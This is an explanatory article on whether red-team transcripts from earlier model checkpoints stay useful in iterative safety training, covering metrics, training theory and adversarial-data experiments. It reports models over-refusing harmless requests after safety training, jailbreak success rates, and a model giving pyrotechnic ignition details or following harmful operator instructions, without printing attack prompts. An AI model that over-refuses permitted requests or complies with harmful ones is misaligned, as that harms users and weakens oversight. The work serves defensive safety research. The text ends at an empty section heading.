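# Stale adversarial data from earlier model versions in iterative safety training

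## What stale adversarial data are and how their usefulness can be measured

Developers train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, and they repeat that training for each new version. The work usually starts with red-teaming, in which people or automated programs try to make the model produce something harmful. The developer records the attacks that worked, trains the model on them, and then attacks the retrained model. After a few rounds, the developer has many records, most of which describe failures of earlier versions of the model.

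A checkpoint is a state of a model saved during or after training, and each released version is one checkpoint. A red-team transcript records the prompt used in one attack, the model's response, and a judgement of whether that response was unsafe. Stale data are training data collected from or against an earlier checkpoint than the one now in training. Fresh data come from the current checkpoint. "Stale" describes only where the data came from, not whether they are still useful.

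### One round of safety training

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a representative round. It begins with a pool of harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Three automated attack methods rewrite these requests into prompts that might get past the current checkpoint's defences, and may revise the prompts based on its replies. A judge marks each response as safe or unsafe, and only the unsafe ones go into the training set, each with the prompt that produced it.

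Those records contain the mistake but not the correction, so the next step adds one. One of the methods in *ReSI* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar shape and gives a suitable answer to both, so that the model learns to tell them apart instead of refusing everything that looks odd. Training then produces several candidate checkpoints. A candidate passes only if its attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that produce an unsafe response) falls on requests kept out of training, and if it still follows instructions and answers harmless questions about as well as the original model. The best candidate becomes the next target and the attacks start again. Zheng and colleagues trained four models this way, and each had one to three successful rounds before no candidate passed. The general term for training on inputs designed to cause failure is adversarial training.

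Training techniques use transcripts in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a good response, and training makes that response more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer trains a model that can follow a user's questions. Second, the developer collects preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labelled, and uses them to train a reward model that scores responses. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement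 learning. It trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

These techniques expose a model to old data in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model learns from the responses in the dataset, so an old dataset means learning from old responses. In RLHF, the prompts and the comparisons used to train the reward model may be old, but the model being trained generates the responses that are scored. Researchers call such responses on-policy, and responses from another model or an earlier checkpoint off-policy.

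RLHF can therefore depend on stale transcripts without anyone having planned it. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 paid workers talked to Anthropic's early models and tried to elicit harmful responses. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic trained the reward model only on attacks against a 52-billion-parameter model whose sole safety measure was a prompt with examples of good behaviour, then used that reward model to train new RLHF models. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, whereas size made no such difference for models that were only prompted. So transcripts from an earlier checkpoint can be useful in safety training, though only a comparison with fresh ones could show how much usefulness was lost.

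### How the parts of a transcript age

A prompt becomes stale when it stops working. *Do Anything Now* (2023) provides an early example. It tested jailbreak prompts (wordings meant to get a model past its refusals) that users had shared online. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well against the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, but about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time against the November snapshot. The November model also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they appeared inside one of the prompts that no longer worked, so OpenAI's update had probably taught it to recognise the wordings themselves. Prompts can also become less popular while the model stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses users' votes on a jailbreak-sharing site to reconstruct how different jailbreaks became dominant during 2023.

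A stored response becomes stale when the current model would no longer write anything like it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) raise a concern they call capability staleness, in which training on a weaker model's responses may make a newer model less capable. They compared fine-tuning models on old responses with fine-tuning them on responses that the same model had just written to a version of the prompt without the misleading part. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's wrong opinion, the old responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and did worse in almost every comparison. For jailbreaks, the old responses came from the preceding generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered harmless requests phrased like attacks more readily after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses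 than after training on its own. Irpan and colleagues suggest that one generation may be too small a gap to do damage, but this remains a guess because their two tests differ in task as well as in the age of the data.

Those were good responses for the model to copy. The response in a successful attack is a bad one, and its age matters for a different reason. If the model has already stopped writing such responses, lowering their probability further corrects very little.

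A label can become outdated when the developer changes the rules, which Irpan and colleagues call specification staleness. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, treat it as routine, since guidelines shift with model capabilities and user behaviour, and someone then has to relabel the data or collect more. OpenAI made a large change of this kind with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, so an old transcript that marks such an answer unsafe would train the model to refuse too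 much.

Labels can also be too permissive. Yuan and colleagues show o3, an earlier OpenAI model, giving full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge because the request read like an engineering problem. A labeller who went by the prompt's apparent intent might well have labelled that answer safe, but it is unsafe under the newer policy, however innocent the prompt's wording.

This is the easiest of the three kinds of ageing to count. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes experts relabelling a fixed set of items after a change of content policy, which shows the company how many labels flip and in which direction. Pinterest does this for content moderation, but a developer could use the same method on transcripts. A developer can also update only part of a transcript. For example, running an old prompt on the current checkpoint and judging the result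 by current rules gives a transcript in which only the prompt is old.

### Residual success, failure coverage and training value

The residual success rate is the share of attacks that worked on an earlier checkpoint and still work on the current one. Failure coverage starts from the current model instead: it is the share of that model's failures that resemble something in the stored data. Training value is how far training on stored data reduces the current model's failures, compared with the same amount of fresh data. One way to write it is

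$$V = \frac{\text{ASR}(M) - \text{ASR}(M_{\text{stored}})}{\text{ASR}(M) - \text{ASR}(M_{\text{fresh}})}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $M$ is the current model, and $M_{\text{stored}}$ and $M_{\text{fresh}}$ are the same model after training on equal amounts of stored and fresh data. All three rates must come from attacks that neither training set contains. Provided that the fresh data help at all, a value of 1 means that the stored data work as well as fresh ones, 0 means that they are wasted, and a negative value means that they do harm.

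In an invented example, a developer holds 1,000 attacks that worked on version 1, and 150 of them still work on version 2, so the residual success rate is 15%. A new campaign finds 400 failures of version 2, of which 100 resemble stored attacks, so failure coverage is 25%. Neither figure determines the training value. Attacks succeed 20% of the time on version 2, and training on fresh data lowers this to 8%. If training on the stored attacks lowers it to 14%, half the reduction from fresh data, the training value is 0.5. With the same residual success rate and failure coverage, training on the stored attacks could instead lower the rate only to 19%, or raise it to 22%.

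The figures differ for several reasons. The 150 attacks that still work may all be variants of one trick, so a single fix could stop them all and leave the other failures in place. The 300 failures that resemble nothing in the stored data may still share a cause with the 100 that do, in which case training on old data would help with more failures than the coverage figure indicates. The 850 attacks that no longer work may be useless, or training on them may be what preserves an earlier fix.

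There is some evidence for that last possibility. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models on three ordinary tasks in turn (writing code, summarising German text, answering science questions) and mixed 500 stored safety examples into each 5,000 task examples. They kept only harmful prompts that the starting model already refused, so the stored prompts had a residual success rate of zero. Yet after supervised training on them, one of the models, Mistral-7B, had an attack success rate on a separate set of harmful requests that averaged 51 percentage points below its starting rate. However, its refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose by 53 points. The experiment had no arm with fresh attacks, so it does not yield a training value either, but it does show that a low residual success rate is not proof that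 the data are spent.

A low residual success rate is equally weak evidence that the model is safe. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds, then tested every version of the attacker on every version of the target. The original attacker's success rate fell from 54.89% on the original target to 3.12% on the final one, but the newest attacker succeeded 73.97% of the time on that final target. The 3.12% only approximates a residual success rate, because the original attacker wrote new prompts for each test instead of replaying stored ones. Takemoto's *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) found a similar pattern in released versions of ChatGPT, where old hand-written jailbreaks became less effective with updates but attacks written anew for each snapshot still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

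The two measures that take less work also require careful counting. Language models answer partly at random, so some of the stored attacks will have succeeded by chance. An attack that works half the time will fail in about half of its re-runs even against the version it first beat, so a residual success rate means little without re-running the attacks on the old checkpoint as a baseline. Long conversations raise another difficulty, because the attacker's later messages reply to what the old model wrote, and the new model may write something different.

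Failure coverage depends on what counts as a resemblance between a new failure and a stored one. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by topic and by style of expression. A new failure may match a stored one on topic but use a style missing from the stored data, and the developer has to decide whether that is a match. Coverage also depends on where attackers look. If they return to the areas where they succeeded last time, they will find failures that resemble the old ones, and the coverage figure will make the stored data look more useful than they are.

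### Old attacks as a test

Developers train on old attacks, but they also use them to test whether attacks that once worked will work again. The residual success rate is the right measure for this purpose. *RvB* (2026) describes such a test of guardrails, which are filters that block harmful requests. Each round's guardrails were tested against the attacks of earlier rounds. Later guardrails did better even against the oldest attacks, so the newer repairs had not undone the older ones.

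Testing on held-out prompts from the training dataset cannot replace testing on unfamiliar attacks. After training with *ReSI*, the Ministral model failed on 2.60% of held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset its training requests came from. Its failure rate was 27.67% under X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method absent from its training.

A developer who trains on the old attacks also loses them as a test, since the model may then score well only because it remembers them. This can happen by accident. About 150,000 published transcripts from one of Anthropic's experiments ended up in the training text of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic concluded in the model's system card (a developer's published account of its tests) that it could no longer rely on related evaluations for that model.

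### Two opposed worries

One worry about keeping old data is that they may miss the current model's weaknesses. Ge and colleagues built their loop on the premise that each update may create new weaknesses, which an attacker has to adapt to find. *Safin-1.5* (2026) gives the same reason for collecting attacks again at every checkpoint, and includes weaknesses introduced by earlier updates among those to look for. Newer versions are also not reliably safer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest of three models did worst on the attacks that all three faced, and transcripts from its predecessors may not show what went wrong in it.

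The opposite worry is that old weaknesses return once training no longer covers them. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado left out the safety examples, the attack success rate of both their models was higher after the sequence of ordinary tasks than before it, regardless of task order. On one test, early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 followed harmful instructions from an application's operator in almost every case, which previous Claude models had rarely done. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with examples of such instructions. It does not think the omission was the sole cause, and fixing the problem also took several other changes.

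The two worries call for opposite mixtures of data, so a developer has to choose a proportion. Zheng and colleagues explicitly set the shares of training examples that go to current attacks, examples replayed from earlier safety training, and general tasks. Their search over these shares starts with current attacks only.

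## Theory: what fixed data can and cannot teach a changing model

A developer choosing that proportion can work out part of the answer from theory. The effect of an old record depends on what it has in common with the current model's failures and on how the training method uses it.

### Stored attacks and the worst current attack

The usual formula for adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

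$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is a small change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes available to the attacker. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. For a language model, $x$ would be a harmful request and $\delta$ a way of rewording it.

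Each training step uses the gradient of the loss to move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Mądry and colleagues compute this gradient at the worst attack on the current model. Danskin's theorem justifies this choice because, near the current parameters, the maximum loss over all attacks changes at the same rate as the loss on the worst attack, so a small step that lowers one also lowers the other. The theorem requires a smooth loss and the exact worst attack. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss under attack still fell consistently in the experiments.

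Training on stored attacks replaces $S$ with a smaller set, collected against an earlier checkpoint. The maximum loss over part of $S$ is at most the maximum over all of it, so a low loss on the stored attacks does not bound the loss under other attacks. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained networks on a simple one-step attack. The larger network correctly classified 95.1% of the images altered by that attack, but 0.0% of those altered by a stronger multi-step attack. Training recomputed the one-step attacks as the network changed, so they were narrow but not stale. A stored set can be narrow in the same way.

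Danskin's theorem also gives no assurance about a step computed on a stored attack. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the stored attack and $g_{\text{now}}$ the gradient on the current worst attack, both taken at the current parameters. A step of size $\eta$ on the stored attack changes the loss on the current worst one by roughly

$$-\eta \, (g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{now}})$$

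If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, a training step on the old attack helps against the new one. If it is zero, the step has no effect on the new attack, and if it is negative, the step makes the model more vulnerable to it.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 2, and its loss is $2-\theta$ under attack A and $\theta$ under attack B. Starting from $\theta = 0$, training on records of attack A raises $\theta$ and lowers the maximum loss until the two losses are equal at $\theta = 1$. Beyond that point, attack B causes the higher loss, so further training on the same records raises the maximum again. Whether the records help therefore depends on the current value of $\theta$.

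### Reweighting old records

Sometimes the old records contain the right kinds of failure in the wrong proportions. Statisticians have a standard correction for this, importance sampling, which multiplies each old record by the ratio of its current frequency to its old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{now}}(z)}{p_{\text{old}}(z)}\, f(z)\right]$$

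In an invented example, 79% of 1,000 old records are role-play attacks, 20% are attacks in translation and 1% are attacks hidden in computer code. The current model's failures divide 20%, 40% and 40%. Reweighting the old records to match these proportions gives each role-play record a weight of about 0.25, each translation record a weight of 2 and each code record a weight of 40. The ten code records then carry 40% of the total weight, so anything peculiar to them has a large influence. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 59, so the 1,000 old records are worth about 59 fresh ones.

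If the old records contain no code attacks, the ratio's denominator is zero and the method fails. Reweighting the other records cannot replace the missing 40%, so the developer has to collect new attacks.

The correction also requires both frequencies. A developer can calculate them for responses, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. But nobody can calculate how likely a human attacker is to type a given prompt against the new version.

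Reinforcement learning uses the ratio for responses, but only when the model has changed little since generating them. In the common form that *DAPO* (2025) describes, the model generates a batch of responses and then takes several training steps on it, 16 in that project's own runs. Each step multiplies a token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Under a clipping rule, traditionally set at 20%, a token adds nothing to the gradient once it has become more than 20% less likely if penalised, or more than 20% more likely if rewarded. On transcripts from a previous release, this rule would exclude most of the tokens whose probabilities had already moved in the intended direction. A penalised token that had become much more likely would still count at its full ratio, however large.

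The proof behind these token-by-token ratios also assumes a separate score for each step of the response, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Group-based methods give one score to a whole response, so the proof does not cover them, and Lanchantin and colleagues used such a method only with fresh responses.

### Coverage in preference learning

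Theorists of preference learning study the same denominators under the name of coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO with RLHF when both start from one fixed set of preference pairs. Both methods try to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $r^*(x,y)$ is the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the checkpoint from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. In the analysis, the reference model also wrote the stored responses.

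Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every possible model $\pi$, every prompt and every response. Anything that any model might say must then have had a fair chance of appearing in the data. Local coverage requires this only of models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Under global coverage, DPO falls short of the best attainable $J$ by an amount of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implied rewards on responses like the stored ones. Without global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that a model can fit the stored responses just as accurately and still fall infinitely short. RLHF has a guarantee of the same form with the local constant, which is never larger and may be far smaller. It needs only the local constant because it measures the KL penalty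 on the model's own new responses, which keeps the model close to the reference. The results assume that the true rewards and the reward model's scores are bounded, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards.

DPO can fail to penalize harmful responses that are missing from its data. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The data compare only the first two, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A model with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the third response is a harmful answer that no old attack elicited, training on these data does not penalize the second model for producing it half the time. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding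 the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, in general, the trained model can behave in any way on responses outside the data. They recommend updating both the data and the reference model in rounds.

These theorems are weaker evidence against old data than they may seem. Song and colleagues show that a bad model is consistent with the data, not that training would find it. Real language models also give every text at least a tiny probability, so coverage never fails completely, although the constant can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Experiments, including those of Lanchantin and colleagues, do find that offline training performs worse than online training, but missing coverage is only one possible explanation.

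In another respect, the theorems overstate the value of old data. They assume a fixed distribution of prompts, but a new jailbreak is a new prompt, and RLHF on old prompts has no guarantee there either. They also assume that the reference model generated the data. In iterative safety training, the reference is often the current checkpoint, while an earlier one generated the data. The data then have to cover any response the current model might produce, including responses the earlier model never would have produced.

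Old data may remain useful because a network does not learn each response separately. Song and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, with preference pairs covering only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50, because the features had the same meaning inside and outside the data. When they removed the shared features, so that each response had to be learned separately, DPO raised the average probability of the responses it had no data on, regardless of their quality. Kim and colleagues found that training a language model on a single pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one. An old attack can therefore help against a new one if the model represents the two in similar ways, which is also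 when their gradients are likely to point in similar directions.

There is also a theoretical case for mixing old and new data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues analyse an algorithm in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) that collects one newly labelled pair at each step and adds a fixed number of pairs drawn at random from an old dataset. They prove that it can need fewer new labels than purely online training, even when the old dataset is too poor to train a good model on its own. The proof assumes that all the labels reflect the same standard of quality, so it does not apply to records labelled under a policy the developer has since replaced.

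### What each training method does with a stale example

The current model may already behave well on a stale example. If it would already write the stored response, supervised fine-tuning on that example changes it very little. In a simplified setting with one adjustable score per response, the update to the stored response's score is proportional to one minus the response's probability, so it is very small at a probability of 0.99. But if the current model would give an equally safe answer in different words, the stored wording has a low probability and training shifts the model strongly towards it. This makes the model no safer and may teach it the older model's style.

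DPO does not discount familiar examples at the start. For a prompt $x$, Rafailov and colleagues treat $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ as the reward that the model implicitly gives to a response $y$. If $y_w$ is the preferred response of a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gradient for one pair is

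$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the factor in front of it sets the weight of the pair. When training starts with the current model as its own reference, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and both values of $\hat r$ are $\beta \log 1 = 0$, so every pair in the dataset starts with weight $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. A pair gets the same initial weight whether the model would write its rejected response one time in five or one time in a million.

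The weight then falls only as the model moves away from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it drops from 1/2 to 1/10 once the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. On a stale pair, most of that movement makes a very rare response even rarer. This barely changes how the model answers that prompt, but it changes parameters the model also uses for other prompts.

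A developer can avoid the equal start by using the checkpoint that wrote the responses as the reference. If the current model already favours the safe response a million times more strongly than that checkpoint did, the pair starts with a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this reference when it is available, because their derivation assumes that the reference model generated the data. However, the penalty for moving away from the reference then ties the new model to the old one.

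In group-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt and training compares each one's reward with the average. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DAPO* gives its score for response $i$, the advantage, as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Suppose a safe response earns 1 and an unsafe one 0. If all the responses are safe, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no gradient. As *ExTra* (2026) spells out, any separate KL penalty is then all that still acts on the model.

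If the model fails on a prompt with probability $p$, a group contains at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. For a failure rate of 5% and eight responses this is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%, so about two groups in three teach nothing. The share depends heavily on both numbers:

| Failure rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 with a failure | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
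| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

With this method, stale prompts mostly waste computing time. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes the effect as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Old prompts can also catch regressions. While the model handles a prompt well, the only computation it requires is sampling. If later training undoes the fix, failures reappear in the groups and the gradient returns without anyone having to notice.

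The alarm works poorly for rare failures, however. *DAPO* discards uniform groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full, so it would usually discard a prompt on which the model fails once in a hundred tries. Yet a released model may receive such a prompt thousands of times. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this kind of filtering for biasing training towards problems of medium difficulty, and draws more samples for the harder prompts instead.

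The zero gradient also depends on the reward having only two values. *CHASE* (2026) trains a defending model partly on about 800 harmful prompts that it already refuses, with a reward that ranks reasoned refusals above curt ones. Groups made up entirely of refusals therefore still produce a gradient, but it only changes how the model refuses. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. A group with four refusals scored 0.90 and four scored 0.92 gets advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a group with four unsafe and four safe responses. Mishra and colleagues analyse a version without the division, in which small differences in reward have small effects.

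### The game-theoretic case for keeping old attacks

An attacker who responds to each new defence gives a further reason to keep old records, as a small game shows. The game has three attacks and three defences, numbered 1 to 3, and each defence fails only against the attack with the same number.

Suppose the defender trains only against the latest attack. After attack 1, it adopts defence 2, which stops attack 1. The attacker switches to attack 2 and succeeds. The defender moves to defence 3, the attacker switches to attack 3, and the defender returns to defence 1, which stops attack 3. This cycle can continue forever, and the defender loses every round even though each update fixes the failure that prompted it.

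A defender who picks one of the three uniformly at random each round loses one round in three on average, whatever the attacker does. No strategy guarantees a lower loss rate, because an attacker who also picks uniformly at random wins a third of the time against any defence. When both sides play this way, the game is at its Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender's guarantee is weak in practice, since an attacker who can try five times against fresh random choices gets through at least once 87% of the time.

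Cycling also occurs in less artificial set-ups. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of its input. Some features carry a signal weak enough for the attacker to reverse. If the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, and retraining on the shifted data removes or reverses the weight. The attacker then shifts the feature back. The paper proves that the classifier never converges when there are enough of these features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. The defender in this proof retrains completely against the latest attack in each round, so ordinary training in small steps may behave better.

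In each round of fictitious play, both players choose the best reply to the frequencies of all the opponent's past moves. If the defender has seen the three attacks five times, three times and once, it picks defence 3, which fails only against the rarest attack. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of the players' moves under this procedure approach an equilibrium. The equivalent in safety training is to train each new version on attacks from every round, in proportion to how often they occurred.

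The guarantee applies only to the mixture of all the defences used so far. A developer normally releases only the latest version, which is still a single defence with a single weakness.

Convergence can also be very slow. For games like the three-attack one, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds if the players always break ties in the same order. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) showed in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that it can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/3}$ with unfavourable tie-breaking. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that larger games can be slower still, even without ties. In their game with 20 moves for each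 player, the rate is $t^{-1/4}$, so a tenfold improvement takes about ten thousand times as many rounds. Over as few rounds as the models in *ReSI* completed, the theory supports keeping old attacks to protect against cycling, but gives little indication of how close the result comes to an equilibrium.

Developers and researchers already use populations of past opponents. *Active Attacks* (2025) pools the attack prompts from all its rounds for the final safety training, so that the last few updates do not dominate it. OpenAI trained an attacking model, *GPT-Red* (2026), against a suite of its own past models up to GPT-5.5, which gives the attacker less reason to specialise in one version's weakness. Self-play methods such as *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) instead let the attacker and defender evolve together.

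The three-attack game assumes that a defender can have only one defence at a time. A large language model may be able to learn all three at once, which adds a fourth defence that works against all three attacks. The defender then doesn't need a mixture, and the cycle ends once training reaches the fourth defence. Old attacks still matter, but now because training needs all three attacks to single out that defence. If attack 1 is the latest, defences 2, 3 and 4 do equally well against it, so training on it alone gives the model no reason to prefer the fourth.

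Whether a model can learn the general defence depends partly on its size. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary images. A language model could similarly refuse everything, which would also stop all three attacks. The game therefore needs a penalty for refusing harmless requests. If the defender loses 1 for each successful attack and the general defence loses $c$ per round through needless refusals, the general defence is better than the equal mixture only when $c$ is below 1/3. The general defence may also fail against a fourth attack, which is missing from the stored records because nobody has tried it yet.

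## Experiments in which people write examples against successive models

In theory, training a model on an old attack helps it resist a new one when it represents the two in similar ways, but theory alone can't show how often that happens. Several research groups collected relevant evidence between 2019 and 2021. They paid people to write examples that a model would get wrong and trained new models on those examples, in most cases over several rounds. The models were far smaller than today's, and most of the tasks were unrelated to safety. However, some groups built equal-sized datasets that differed mainly in which model the writers were trying to beat, as a fair comparison of old and fresh data requires.

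### Questions that beat three generations of model

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked in *Beat the AI* whether adversarial datasets become outdated as models improve. Their task was reading comprehension, in which a model receives a passage and a question and picks out the words in the passage that answer it. All their models first learned the task from SQuAD, a public dataset of questions that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

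Workers wrote questions against three models of increasing strength. BiDAF, a 2017 design, learned the task mostly from SQuAD. BERT and RoBERTa were first trained on large amounts of general text, RoBERTa more thoroughly. A worker read a passage, typed a question, highlighted the right answer and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again. Only questions the model got wrong went into the dataset. Each model's dataset had 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. Workers succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

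The main measure is F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the human one. It combines precision $P$, the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the human answer, with recall $R$, the share of words in the human answer that the model included:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the human answer is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, usually written as 80. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. During collection, an answer with an F1 above 40 counted as correct.

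Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of RoBERTa on different sets of questions and tested them on the 1,000 test questions that had beaten RoBERTa. Some copies learned from 10,000 questions of one kind only, and others also learned from the whole of SQuAD:

| Training questions | F1 after 10,000 questions alone | F1 with all of SQuAD as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions only | 22.1 | 26.7 |
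| Questions that beat BiDAF | 39.9 | 42.4 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 38.8 | 43.7 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 41.0 | 45.9 |

When RoBERTa is trained without the rest of SQuAD, questions written against RoBERTa raise its score by 18.9 points over ordinary questions. Questions written against BiDAF raise it by 17.8 points, about 94% as much, and the difference is within the usual variation between training runs. When all of SQuAD is included, the RoBERTa questions are clearly better, raising the score by 19.2 points, while the BiDAF questions raise it by 15.7, about 82% as much.

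The 82% figure is more useful because a developer would rarely train on adversarial examples alone. It is also closer to the training value defined earlier, because the baseline is the kind of model the workers attacked, with no extra data. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the RoBERTa questions learns too many of their peculiarities, and that adding ordinary questions counteracts this.

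BERT followed the same pattern. On new questions written to beat BERT, it scored slightly higher after training only on questions written to beat BiDAF than after training only on those written to beat BERT (48.8 against 47.9). When the training data also included SQuAD, the BiDAF questions produced about 84% of the gain that the BERT questions did.

Questions that BiDAF got wrong were more useful for training its successors than for training BiDAF itself. After training on 10,000 such questions, BiDAF scored 11.6 on new ones of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions.

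The old questions also covered some weaknesses that the newer ones mostly left out. In a sample of 100 from each set, 11% of the BiDAF questions required a comparison, versus 1% of the BERT questions and 3% of the RoBERTa questions. RoBERTa scored 55.4 on DROP, a separate dataset, after training on the BiDAF questions and 51.2 after training on the RoBERTa questions, possibly because 60% of the sampled DROP questions were comparisons.

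Training RoBERTa on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets worked better still, raising its score on the questions that beat it from 45.9 to 52.7. That run had three times as many adversarial questions, which may account for part of the improvement.

The BiDAF questions remained useful for training but became much less useful as a test. The original BiDAF scored 5.5 on them. After training on all the sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1, close to the 78.5 that people scored, so the questions left little room to measure further progress. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) tracks the same decline in other human-written datasets. By the paper's measure, TrickMe was the hardest for the models of 2020 but lost much of its difficulty over the next four years, while a newer set called AdvQA lost the least.

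### Failures that disappear on retraining

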